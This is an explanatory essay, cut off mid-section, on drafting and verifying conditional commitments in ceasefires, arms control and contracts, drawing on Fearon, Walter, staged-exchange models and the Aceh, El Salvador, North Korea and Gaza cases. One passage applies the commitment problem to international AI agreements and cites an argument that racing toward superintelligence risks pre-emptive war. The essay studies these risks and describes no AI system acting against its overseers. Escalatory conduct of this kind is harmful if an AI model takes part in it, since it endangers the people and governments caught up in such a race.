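# Drafting and verifying conditional commitments when compliance is disputed

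## What a conditional commitment is and how its compliance comes to be disputed

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if a stated event happens or another party acts. For example, an insurer promises to pay if a house burns down, and a government promises to lift sanctions once another government has shipped its enriched uranium abroad. Peace agreements, arms control treaties and company mergers contain many such promises because they allow parties who distrust each other to agree to things that neither would do unconditionally. But a party that doesn't want to keep its promise can claim that the condition has not been met, an excuse that an unconditional promise does not offer.

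### The six parts of a condition

Take an invented clause from a ceasefire between two armed parties: "A withdraws when B has disarmed." A working condition has six parts, and this clause supplies two of them. It names an act (A's withdrawal) and a condition (B's disarmament). It leaves out the evidence that would show B to have disarmed, the certifier (the person or body that decides whether B has met the condition), the deadline, and the consequence of failure. A fuller version might run as follows:

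> A moves all its troops south of the river within thirty days after a commission of three neutral officers reports, from a count at the agreed depots, that B has handed in every weapon on the annexed list. If the commission has not reported this by 1 June, A may stay where it is and B loses the money it placed with the bank.

The parties can still quarrel over this text, but they now have a list, a count, a commission and a date to quarrel about.

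Even the longer text doesn't settle whether B has promised to disarm. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a model code for international commercial contracts, reserves the word "condition" for uncertain future events, such as an antitrust clearance, and treats a step that a party has undertaken to perform as an obligation. If B promised to disarm and keeps its weapons, it is in breach, and A may have remedies beyond refusing to withdraw. If B was merely free to disarm, it has breached nothing, and the only consequence is that A doesn't have to withdraw. Diplomats tend to use "condition" for both uncertain events and promised steps, so a drafter has to say separately whether B is obliged to disarm.

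Commercial lawyers have already dealt with most of these tricks, though no court will apply a commercial code to a militia. Suppose the clause read "A withdraws when A decides that B has done enough." UNIDROIT's code treats a condition that depends wholly on the promising party's discretion as a sign that the party may not have meant to bind itself, in which case it owes nothing. Or suppose A shells the depots so that B cannot hand anything in, then points to the missing report. The code does not let a party that blocks a condition in bad faith rely on its failure. In the code's example, a software owner regrets a licensing deal and bribes the independent engineer whose approval the deal requires; the owner must perform anyway. Likewise, a party that obtains a favourable certificate through bribery may not rely on it.

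### Conditions before, during and after

Conditions also differ in when they operate. Clark, in *Conditional Promises*, a chapter of a handbook on contract law, lists three kinds. Under a condition precedent, the other side has no right to performance until the event has happened, so A need not withdraw until B has disarmed. Under a concurrent condition, both sides must perform, or stand ready to perform, at the same time, as when two armies exchange prisoners on a bridge. A condition subsequent ends an existing duty. For example, A has withdrawn and must stay out, but that duty ends if B rearms.

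Whether a condition is precedent or subsequent determines which party benefits when compliance is uncertain. Suppose nobody can tell whether B still has weapons. If disarmament is a condition precedent, A's troops stay where they are until somebody proves that the weapons are gone. If rearmament is a condition subsequent, the troops have already left, and they stay out until somebody proves that the weapons are back. The uncertainty favours A under the first wording and B under the second, which is one reason parties fight so hard over drafting that looks technical.

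Under UNIDROIT, a condition that ends a duty takes effect only for the future unless the parties agree otherwise, so it does not undo what they have already done. In a commercial contract, the consequences are mostly a matter of accounting. Between armed parties they can be grave, because one side's army can march back across a river more easily than the other side can replace weapons it has melted down.

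### Why parties refuse a deal that both prefer

Good drafting is often not enough, because a side that knows when it must perform may still not want to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that because war is costly, for almost any war there is some settlement that both sides would have preferred. One of his explanations for their failure to reach it is the commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to go back on the settlement.

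His example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to keep the peace. Repeated interaction doesn't solve this, because strategies such as tit-for-tat reward cooperation and punish cheating in the next round, and a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other.

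Fearon puts the point in a small model. Two states divide something worth 1, and state A's share is $x$. If A attacks first it wins with probability $p_f$; if it waits and B attacks, A wins with the lower probability $p_s$. War costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. A keeps the peace only if $x > p_f - c_A$, and B only if $x < p_s + c_B$. A share that satisfies both exists only when

$$p_f - p_s < c_A + c_B$$

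that is, when the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined cost of fighting. Let war cost each side 0.1. If A's chances are 0.55 when it strikes first and 0.45 when it strikes second, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. Raise the first figure to 0.70 and lower the second to 0.40, and A will not keep the peace for less than 0.60 while B will not keep it if A gets more than 0.50. Divisions that both would prefer to war still exist, since the two cannot both strike first. None of them enforces itself.

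Fearon did not think this extreme case was common. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders with strong views about striking first did not reason in quite this way, and he expects first-strike advantages mostly to shrink the room for agreement and so aggravate other causes of war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* calls Fearon's conditions necessary for war but not sufficient. Powell (2006) broadened the idea, arguing that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems too. The inequality is the useful part for a drafter because it shows that an agreement can change either what a party gains by cheating or what it loses.

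In Fearon's model the odds come from geography and military technology, but in a civil war the peace treaty itself changes them. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, observes that two states that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, while a government and its rebels have to merge into one country with one army. A side that complies therefore gives up its means of punishing the other for not complying. She argues that complying in small steps only delays this, because every plan eventually reaches a point past which a group can no longer defend itself, and an opponent can wait for that point. Even a plan that is 95 per cent safe does not reassure people who expect to die if it fails.

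Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. In six of them an outside power guaranteed the parties' security during the transition, and all six ended in a settlement. Of the 35 without a guarantee, 33 ended in victory for one side. That comparison somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because many of those wars never reached formal negotiations. Only 17 of the 41 did, which leaves eleven that negotiated without a guarantee. Two of these settled, still a far lower rate than among the wars with a guarantee. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, are also consistent with her explanation, since the parties there had no organised armies to disband. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, the rebels signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops.

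Six cases is a small sample, however, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold. A settlement also doesn't ensure permanent peace. Sudan, one of the six, returned to civil war in 1983. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, argues that settlements need guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government as well as protection during demobilisation.

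### Four kinds of dispute

A commitment problem can stop a deal from being signed. Perhaps more often, the parties sign and then accuse each other. Their accusations fall into four kinds, which the invented clause can illustrate.

| The parties disagree about | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | B will disarm once A has left; A will leave once B has disarmed. | A fixed sequence, smaller or simultaneous steps, a deposit, an outside guarantee |
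| Meaning | B has handed in its rifles and kept its mortars. | A definition, or a body with power to interpret the text |
| Who controls the actor | A militia friendly to B fires on A's troops, and B disowns it. | A list of those whom the agreement binds, and a rule on who answers for them |
| Fact | A alleges a hidden arms store, and B denies that it exists. | Evidence, and a certifier whom both sides accept |

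Disputes over order are the hardest to fix with better wording. *Conditions*, a chapter in a contracts casebook, describes a 1773 case in which a seller was to convey a business and a buyer was to put up a bond securing the price. The contract did not specify which came first. The Court of King's Bench in London ruled that the bond did, because its whole purpose was to protect the seller. This reasoning works when only one of the two steps is a safeguard. But in "A withdraws when B has disarmed", the disarmament protects A and the withdrawal protects B, so the purpose of the steps does not determine their order.

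Clear obligations do not help much here either. JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026) reports that Nickolay Mladenov, the envoy for Gaza of the US-backed Board of Peace, insisted in late November 2026 that nobody could claim the obligations there were unclear or that compliance could not be measured. Yet Israel had rejected a plan, accepted by Hamas, to pair gradual disarmament with staged withdrawal, according to The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026). Infobae's *Irán insiste en el memorando de entendimiento de junio con EEUU* (2026) describes an Iranian plan for reopening the Strait of Hormuz that also stages the two sides' actions, with the United States acting on the first day and Iran on the second.

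When a dispute is about what a commitment means, both sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a violation. *In Mideast and around the world, everyone's talking 'ceasefire'* (ABC News, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that in the Middle East "a ceasefire is when you're shooting in a more moderate manner." In the same article, the political scientist Daniel Sobelman describes how the parties there work out what counts as a violation through violent bargaining. More inspectors would have documented more of the shooting without settling whether the agreement forbade it.

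Disputes over control raise a different difficulty. The parties may agree that shots were fired, that the text forbids firing, and even who fired, but have no rule for deciding whether B is responsible for what those men did. Evidence that B gave them orders or supplies is relevant only once the agreement says how much support makes B responsible.

The fourth kind is the only one in which the problem is simply a lack of knowledge. B's own statement is weak evidence here, since an honest B and a cheating B would both declare that the weapons are gone. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan could not persuade Russia of its strength by announcing it, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and it could not explain how it meant to win without spoiling the plan. A party that wants to prove its compliance may likewise have to choose between making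 an unconvincing statement and disclosing information that weakens its position.

One incident can raise all four kinds of dispute. B might first deny that there is an arms store, then, when shown pictures of it, say that it belongs to a militia. When the militia turns out to take B's orders, B replies that mortars were never on the list, and finally that A should have left a month ago. It is better for a judge to start with the meaning of the text, because that determines which facts are relevant. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same four disputes: which state pauses first, what counts as training a new model, whether a government answers for a company or an ally that does not pause, and whether a data centre is being used as its owner declared. These agreements also face the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument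 to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in that period.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Parties to a disputed agreement often call for "verification" when they want one of three things. Monitoring is the collection of information by satellites, seismometers, cameras or inspectors. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as including monitoring, analysis and the judgement on whether a party has complied. Enforcement is the other parties' response to a breach. In the fuller version of the invented clause, the count at the depots is monitoring, the commission's report completes the verification, and the loss of the deposit is enforcement.

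Even specialists use the terms "monitoring" and "verification" loosely. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft distinguishes monitoring from verification, which he calls a judgement made at the political level, but then says he will use the two words interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping because better instruments improve monitoring without necessarily settling that judgement. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set up consultative bodies under their arms treaties to discuss compliance. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) credit these bodies with resolving many technical issues, but find that success in raising and resolving compliance concerns often depended on politics.

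UNIDIR points out that verification can deter cheating without catching every cheat, because a violator cannot be sure whether, or for how long, it will stay hidden. But the prospect of discovery will not stop a party that is willing to bear the consequences. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. If B can dig up its mortars overnight and the commission visits once a month, A may not learn of the breach until B fires them.

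## Choosing who acts first

How much a party loses from a breach depends on what it has already given up, which depends on the order in which the two sides act. The hypothetical clause "A withdraws when B has disarmed" makes B act first and bear all the risk. A drafter could instead have A act first, have both act at once, have them alternate in small steps, or have each hand its part to a third party.

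The side that acts first must trust the other to follow through, and it may have no legal remedy if the other side doesn't. A militia that has handed in its rifles, for example, usually cannot sue. Still, an agreement with one clear first mover is simple to run, because only one event needs checking before the other side must act. It can be the right choice where the first mover could bear the loss or easily reverse its action.

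If both sides act at the same time, neither has to trust the other to act later. Two armies can swap prisoners on a bridge this way because the swap takes minutes and everyone present can see it. But disarming ten thousand fighters takes months, so there is no single moment when the other side could do its part in exchange.

In a staged exchange, each side's step releases the other's next one, so the side that acts first risks only one step at a time. Disarmament and troop withdrawal proceeded in matched stages like this in the Indonesian province of Aceh in 2005. Delivering to a third party reduces the risk further, since neither side receives anything until both have delivered. House buyers do this when a lawyer holds their money until the deed arrives. This method works for money, documents or rifles, which a lawyer or neutral officer can hold, but not for a hilltop or the knowledge of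 how to build a missile.

### What contract law does when the parties are silent

Section 234 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, sets a default order of performance. If both sides can perform at the same time, they must, as when a shopkeeper hands over a bicycle while the customer pays. If only one side's performance takes time, that side goes first, so a builder finishes the house before the owner owes the price. UNIDROIT (2016) has the same rule for international contracts. Both texts apply these defaults unless the agreement or the circumstances indicate otherwise.

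Trans-Lex's *Principle of simultaneous performance; right to withhold performance* (2016) treats simultaneous performance and the right to withhold it as one principle of cross-border commercial law. The right protects each side from giving credit, but it can also produce a standstill in which nobody is at fault. Open Casebook's *Breach*, which reprints parts of the Restatement, explains that failing to perform is a breach only once performance is due, and that one side's duty may depend on the other's performing or offering to perform. A drafter can avoid the standstill by naming a day and a place at which each side must appear ready to perform, so that if only one appears, the other is in default.

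The default rule works badly for soldiers. If the text says only that A shall withdraw and B shall disarm, B must go first because disarmament takes months and withdrawal takes a day. But B cannot get back what it gave up. The builder in the same position can go to court, and often receives progress payments too. American law also lets a party with reasonable grounds for doubt demand assurance that the other side will perform, and suspend its own performance until it gets an answer. Without a judge to decide which doubts are reasonable, either army could use that right as an excuse to stop.

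### One exchange, with and without a deposit

Suppose A and B each give up something they value at 100 and receive something they value at 150, so each gains 50 if both perform. If A goes first, B receives its 150 and can then either perform, for a gain of 50, or default, for a gain of 150. If B defaults, A is 100 worse off than if it had never signed. A can foresee this, so it does not perform, and both miss the gain of 50.

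A deposit can save the deal. If a neutral bank holds 100 of B's money and B loses it on default, B no longer profits from defaulting. At exactly 100 B is indifferent, so a careful A would ask for slightly more. A needs no deposit of its own, because it never holds anything of B's before A has performed. The figure of 100 also assumes that every default is detected. If the certifier has only a 50% chance of finding against a defaulting B, the deposit has to be 200. If the bank pays the forfeited deposit to A, this compensates A but also gives A a reason to allege a default that never happened.

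A deposit of 100 is as large as everything B is giving up, and many parties could not raise it or agree on a bank to hold it. If A and B split the exchange into ten equal steps, then at each step A gives up 10, then B gives up 10, and each receives something worth 15. The most B can gain by defaulting at any one step is 10, so a deposit of 10 is enough. The bank holds that same deposit until the end.

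After A's tenth step, B has nothing more to receive from A, so without a deposit it keeps its last tenth and gains 10. A can foresee this and does not take its tenth step. The ninth step then becomes the last, and B has the same reason to default there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the exchange never starts. This is the last-step problem, and dividing the deal into more steps does not remove it.

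The way to deal with it is to treat the end of the agreement differently from the middle. During the middle, B risks losing the rest of the deal if it defaults, and that threat does some of the deposit's work. Let $s_k$ be the value to B of what it must hand over at step $k$, $R_k$ the total it still has to hand over in later steps, and $D$ the deposit. Each later unit that B hands over brings it half a unit of net gain, so B performs if

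$$s_k \le D + \tfrac{1}{2}R_k$$

At the last step $R_k$ is zero, so the deposit has to cover everything. Earlier steps can be larger, each up to one and a half times the next. Ten steps shrinking this way from about 34 to just under 1 need a deposit of only 0.9. But A's opening step is 34 instead of 10, and A loses all of it if it has misjudged B. Equal steps are therefore safer for a first mover unless it is fairly sure of the other side's interests, in which case shrinking steps suit it better.

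Another solution, used by lawyers, is for both sides to complete the final step at the same time. When land is sold by instalments in the United States, the buyer pays over several years before receiving title. According to Chest of Books' *Absolute Promises*, a passage from an old treatise, the last instalment and the transfer of the land become dependent on each other, so the seller cannot collect the final payment and keep the land. A peace agreement could likewise end with a prisoner exchange or a joint signing, even if the parties had to take turns on every earlier step.

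### From Schelling to the gradualism models

The idea of splitting a bargain into small steps goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1956 essay on bargaining became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, ranks the book as a classic of social theory. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each would be tempted to cheat once the other had paid. If they divide the money into a series of small gifts, neither risks more than one gift at a time. He also recommended settling minor matters first, so each side could show it understood what trust would be worth later.

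The Red Cross gifts also have a last instalment, so the backward reasoning applies to them. Later economists worked out when a gradual exchange can hold without a court or deposit. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, studied an extreme case where a seller invests, a buyer can enjoy the whole benefit without paying, and no contract is enforceable. In a single exchange, the seller invests nothing. With instalments, the seller invests a little, the buyer repays it, and the relationship may end for outside reasons after each round. Neither side knows which round will be the last, so they can't reason backwards from a fixed final step.

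They proved that investment can then take place, and that the total gain approaches the best possible as the risk of a breakdown approaches zero. The instalments have to shrink because, as in the worked exchange, the buyer has less to lose when less is still to come. In their numerical example, with a 10 per cent risk of breakdown after every round, the first instalment alone secures 70 per cent of the best possible gain, and the average over all outcomes is 90 per cent. They contrast this with an earlier model of venture capital, in which each round leaves the investor with more collateral and the instalments can eventually grow.

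The buyer in that model can only pay or not pay. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) is a closer match for cases where both sides give up something they can never take back, and it mentions disarmament as an application. In its model, two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period, and neither can ever lower its level. Cooperation leaves the player who offers it worse off and the other better off. Each player can therefore punish the other only by refusing to go further. If both jumped immediately to full cooperation, neither would have anything left to withhold, so cooperation has to rise gradually, and it never quite reaches its limit.

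How far cooperation rises depends on the payoffs. Let $\delta$ be the weight that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. When costs and benefits are proportional to the level of cooperation, the players approach full cooperation if $\delta$ is above a threshold and do not cooperate at all if it is below. If the loss of 100 and the gain of 150 in the worked exchange recur every period, the threshold is $\delta = 100/150$, or about 0.67. With $\delta = 0.9$, the best path starts with 26 per cent of the whole exchange, each later step is 74 per cent as large as the one before, and the players have completed 95 per cent after ten steps.

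When payoffs change smoothly, the players stop short of full cooperation however patient they are. Near full cooperation, another joint step adds almost nothing to their combined welfare, but each player would still gain appreciably by skipping their own part. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, full cooperation is 1, and players with $\delta = 0.8$ approach only 0.8. A drafter might reasonably conclude that the last few per cent of a disarmament plan need some support other than the promise of further steps.

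In the model, players who take turns can never do better than players who move together. In the proportional case, though, this disadvantage disappears as the players become more patient. When patient parties make an exchange in many small steps, who goes first matters much less than they may think.

Alternation does worse when the benefit depends on finishing a joint project. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) modelled two partners who took turns paying towards a project, with no refunds. Some worthwhile projects could remain unfinished. When the partners pledged money that fell due only once the pledges covered the whole cost, the outcome was efficient. This is a strong argument for having a third party hold the pledges, at least where half a project is worth little, as might be the case for a demining programme that clears every other field.

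All three models assume that the parties are good at reasoning backward from the last step, but people do not always behave as that reasoning predicts. Pitchford and Snyder point to experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and take the money or to let the pot grow. In theory the first player should end it at once, but real players usually continue for several rounds. They suggest that slight altruism may be enough to get a small final step completed, since a builder may hammer in the last nail for free. That seems plausible between a builder and a customer, but much less so between armies, because the last step may decide who can still fight.

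The most important assumption here is that each side sees exactly what the other has done. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, as in Lockwood and Thomas's, the most effective response to a default is to stop for good. Parties who followed that rule while disputing what had happened could end a sound agreement over a breach that never occurred.

### Reversible and irreversible steps

Ten steps that look equal can leave the two sides in very different positions. Suppose B melts down a tenth of its weapons at each step and A withdraws from a tenth of the territory. A can undo its steps far more easily than B can. For simplicity, assume A loses nothing by sending its troops back.

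After three steps A could take back territory worth 30 to it, but it would lose the remaining seven steps, from which it expects to gain 35, so it stays out. After four steps it could take back 40 and has only 30 left to gain, so it returns. By the end it could take back the full 100 without losing any future gains. The ten small steps limited what B could steal at any moment, but they didn't stop A from retaking the territory. Only a deposit of 100 from A would do that, and the bank would have to keep the money for as long as A could march back.

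So a drafter should compare what each step would take to reverse as well as to perform. The aim is for each side to be able to recover roughly the same share of what it has given up if the agreement breaks down after any step. The following pairings illustrate the method.

| One side's step | What reversing it takes | A reasonable match |
|---|---|---|
| Troops pull back a few kilometres | A day's march | Weapons go into a store with two locks, one key for each side |
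| Troops leave, demolish their base and let a neutral force in | Months of rebuilding, and a clash with the neutral force | Weapons are melted down |
| A government suspends sanctions | A signature, or a snapback clause that restores them | A factory stops production but keeps its machines |
| A government releases frozen money | Usually impossible once the other side has spent it | Enriched uranium leaves the country |

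The parties should take reversible steps early, when they know least about each other, and irreversible ones later. Within each pair of steps, the side whose step is easier to reverse should normally go first, since it can undo the step if the other side fails to respond. So in the invented clause, A should pull back from the first strip before B gives up any weapons. Under the contract-law default, B would have gone first.

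Where no natural match exists, the drafter can alter the steps. Schelling observed that two countries wanting to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. Similarly, demolishing the bridges behind a withdrawing army makes the withdrawal harder to reverse. The drafter can also make an irreversible step less final at first, by having a side store its weapons for a year before destroying them.

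Lockwood and Thomas found that some reversibility can help cooperation. Reversibility makes cheating more profitable, but it also lets the victim punish the cheat by withdrawing cooperation already given. The second effect is stronger when the amount of reversibility is small. This result assumes that both sides can reverse to the same degree. When only A can, as in the example, A gains more from cheating and B has no added means of punishing it.

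Some steps are also hard to divide. If B reaches Walter's point of no return when it gives up the sixth of ten equal shares of its weapons, that step matters far more than the others, even though it involves the same number of weapons. Pitchford and Snyder likewise accept that their scheme may fail when investments can't be made in small amounts. A step that can't be divided needs a deposit or an outside guarantee large enough to cover that step alone.

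### How many steps are too many?

More steps mean more occasions for a dispute. Suppose that each step carries a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, regardless of its size. The worked exchange then looks like this:

| Equal steps | Deposit B needs | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 5 | 64% |

If the risk of a false alarm depended on the number of weapons counted rather than the number of inspections, extra steps would add no risk. Real inspections probably fall between these two cases. Inspections also cost money. With ten steps, each side gains 5 per step, so an inspection that costs each side 5 would cancel the entire gain. The effect is worse without a deposit. Pitchford and Snyder note that any known, fixed cost per step makes their whole exchange unravel, because late steps become too small to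 be worth the cost and the exchange again has a last step.

The party that judges each step may make the problem worse by adding requirements along the way. *Project Design with Limited Commitment and Teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2013) studies a manager who decides what a team must achieve before the manager will sign off a project. A manager who cannot commit to the requirements early has an incentive to extend the project as it progresses. A government that decides when its opponent has disarmed enough would face a similar temptation. The annexed list of weapons in the fuller version of the invented clause helps because it fixes the requirements before the first step.

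Sabotage is harder to deal with, because a faction that hates the agreement has to succeed only once, and a longer timetable gives it more chances. Larger steps at the start help somewhat, because much of the exchange is then complete before a breakdown. A drafter can also provide that a disputed incident suspends only the matching step, for a fixed number of days, while everything else continues. The models' rule of stopping permanently after a breach is too severe when outsiders can fake one. But a milder rule weakens the deterrent against small cheating, so the deposit has to be large enough to compensate.

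A stronger side can sometimes tell the weaker one to go first instead of splitting the exchange into steps. If B is desperate enough, it may disarm on a bare promise, and if A can take what it wants by force with acceptable losses, it needs no agreement at all. Between these extremes, A's strength does not help it much, because the stronger A is, the more reason B has to expect that A will default. B then refuses, and A forgoes its gain of 50. A strong party can usually take a small, reversible first step or post a deposit without serious harm to itself, and it may lose less that way than by trying to compel a frightened opponent to trust it.

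## How staged exchanges have worked and failed: Aceh, El Salvador, North Korea and Gaza

### Aceh: four stages in four months

The peace agreement in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, comes closer than most real cases to the matched steps of the worked exchange. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM, from its Indonesian name) had fought for independence from Indonesia since 1976. On 15 August 2005 the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding in Helsinki, after talks led by the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari. GAM gave up its claim to independence and promised to demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons. The government promised an amnesty, self-government, local political parties and the withdrawal of all soldiers and police it had brought in from outside the province.

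GAM handed over its weapons and Indonesian troops withdrew in four stages from 15 September to 31 December. In each stage, GAM handed over weapons first, and troops left as soon as the Aceh Monitoring Mission had verified them. The European Union ran the mission with Norway, Switzerland and five south-east Asian states. Its monitors cut up the weapons on the spot, so GAM could not take them back, but at each stage it gave up no more than about a quarter of the promised total before troops withdrew.

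| Stage (2005) | Weapons handed in | Weapons accepted | Soldiers withdrawn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 279 | 243 | 6,700 |
| October | 291 | 233 | 6,100 |
| November | 286 | 222 | 5,600 |
| December | 162 | 142 | 7,600 |
| Total | 1,018 | 840 | 26,000 |

Nearly 6,000 police left as well. The mission rejected 178 weapons that did not meet its standard, and the government disputed 71. Such disputes could have stopped the exchange at any stage, but the memorandum gave the head of the mission, the Dutch diplomat Pieter Feith, the power to make rulings binding on both sides, with a final appeal to the chairman of Ahtisaari's mediation organisation. In practice, the mission dealt with most complaints in regular meetings with both sides' representatives, who knew that Feith could rule if they failed to agree.

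GAM had promised to give up all its arms, but no inspector could have proved that it had none left hidden. The fixed figure of 840 also helped because monitors could check it by counting. It let GAM keep a few rifles without anyone having to declare the agreement broken, which a government more worried about a relapse might not have accepted.

The delays came afterwards, on the political promises. Indonesia's parliament was due to pass a law on Aceh's self-government by 31 March 2006 but passed it in July, when GAM had no weapons left to withhold. This is an example of the last-step problem. The European Union and its partners extended the monitoring mission, originally planned for six months, until December 2006. It ended a few days after a former GAM member was elected governor. The monitors' presence made further delay more embarrassing for Jakarta, though it couldn't compel parliament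 to act. Promises outside the staged exchange did worse. The memorandum's truth commission, for example, did not start work until 2016.

### El Salvador: a calendar that the UN kept rewriting

The government of El Salvador and the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), a coalition of left-wing guerrilla groups, signed a peace agreement in January 1992 after twelve years of civil war. The FMLN would dissolve its army and become a legal political party. In return, the government would shrink the armed forces, dismiss officers with bad human rights records, replace the security forces with civilian police, and transfer land to former fighters and their supporters.

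The FMLN was to demobilise in five groups, each a fifth of its force, between 1 May and 31 October. The calendar scheduled government steps alongside these stages. Meanwhile, FMLN fighters gathered in agreed camps and put their weapons into locked containers. The UN observer mission, ONUSAL, monitored this and also verified the government's actions. The FMLN would destroy the weapons only at the end.

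In El Salvador, both sides fell behind almost at once. Instead of abolishing the National Guard and the Treasury Police, two forces with terrible records, the government turned them into army units under new names. The FMLN kept the first fifth of its fighters in camp past the 1 May deadline. UN officials negotiated a new calendar in June, and those fighters demobilised on 30 June. Land transfers then stalled, so the UN negotiated a second calendar in August, and the next fifth left the camps in September.

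In October the FMLN announced that it would not finish demobilising on time without the land. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed terms for the land transfers, which both sides accepted, and a new final date of 15 December. President Alfredo Cristiani then delayed part of the army's reduction. Boutros-Ghali sent two senior officials to San Salvador to restart the exchange, and the last group demobilised on 15 December, 45 days late.

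The UN could move the dates while keeping each side's steps tied to the other's. Each time one side fell short, the other withheld its matching step, the ceasefire held, and a third party both trusted worked out a new sequence of steps. If the original dates had been strict conditions, either side could have treated the agreement as over by June.

ONUSAL's verification was less successful. In May 1993, five months after the UN had declared the FMLN's military structure dissolved, a hidden arms store belonging to one of the FMLN's groups exploded in Managua, Nicaragua. The FMLN had given the UN a false inventory. It then disclosed more than a hundred caches in El Salvador and neighbouring countries, holding roughly 30 per cent of its arsenal. The government was still keeping senior officers whom an independent commission had told it to remove. Each side had held something back as insurance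 after the exchange was supposed to be complete. The agreement survived, probably because both sides were already preparing for the elections of March 1994 and had more to lose by returning to war. By August 1993 the FMLN had given up the hidden weapons, and the government had removed the remaining officers.

### North Korea: inspection left for later

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. Under the agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, including a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant there for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

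The two sides' later steps alternated. Once builders had completed a "significant portion" of the new reactors, North Korea had to satisfy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about how much plutonium it had made before any key nuclear components would be delivered. As the components arrived, North Korea would start sending its spent fuel abroad. It would finish dismantling the old plants when the second reactor was complete. The drafting looks careful, because neither side had to make its biggest concession before the other had invested heavily.

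The freeze lasted eight years, and IAEA inspectors at Yongbyon confirmed it. But construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule, and builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. The framework specified when the IAEA's investigation of past plutonium production had to be finished, but not when it had to start. The IAEA expected the investigation to take three or four years, so Washington wanted it to begin at once to avoid delaying delivery of the reactor components. North Korea replied that it was not yet obliged to comply.

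A bigger dispute followed in October 2002, when US officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and said North Korean negotiators had admitted it. North Korea denied the admission. The consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries after November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could confirm the freeze at Yongbyon, which was not in dispute, but the framework had no certifier who could decide whether the alleged enrichment entitled Washington to stop the oil.

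China then hosted talks with the two Koreas, Japan, Russia and the United States. In a joint statement of September 2005, the six governments agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action", but they did not list the actions. They promised only to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". Within a day, North Korea declared that it had to receive the reactor before it gave up its weapons programme, while the United States held that disarmament had to come first.

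Two agreements in 2007 finally specified what each side would do. North Korea would shut down and then disable Yongbyon and declare its nuclear programmes. In return, it would receive up to a million tonnes of oil or equivalent aid, and the United States would begin taking it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. When oil arrived late, North Korea slowed the removal of fuel rods from the reactor, which is roughly how a staged exchange should handle a small delay.

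The exchange broke down over checking the declaration. North Korea delivered it in June 2008 and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day. President George W. Bush told Congress that he intended to remove the country from the terrorism list, which the law allowed after 45 days. When the period ended in August, the United States kept North Korea on the list and asked for a verification protocol, written rules on where inspectors could go and whether they could take samples. North Korea objected that the deal had not included this, stopped disabling the plant and began restoring it.

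Both governments had reasonable arguments. The 2007 text tied North Korea's removal from the terrorism list to disablement and a declaration, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had said openly in June that Washington was bringing verification forward from a later phase. But a declaration that nobody can check is of little use, especially as American analysts had found traces of enriched uranium on material that North Korea itself had supplied. In October the United States removed North Korea from the list after receiving spoken assurances about sampling. North Korea then denied having agreed to sampling. Talks in December ended without a protocol, and in 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a second nuclear device. If the negotiators had tried to settle the sampling rules in 2007, they might have failed to reach any agreement, but they would have learned that before giving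 North Korea the oil and removing it from the list.

### Gaza: a roadmap without a timetable

The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 began with a quick exchange of hostages for prisoners. Under President Trump's 20-point plan, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), Hamas was to return every hostage, living or dead, within 72 hours. Israel was then to free 250 prisoners serving life sentences and 1,700 detainees. The exchange went through, although recovering the bodies took much longer. Israeli troops also pulled back to a demarcation line known as the Yellow Line, which left them holding 53 per cent of the territory.

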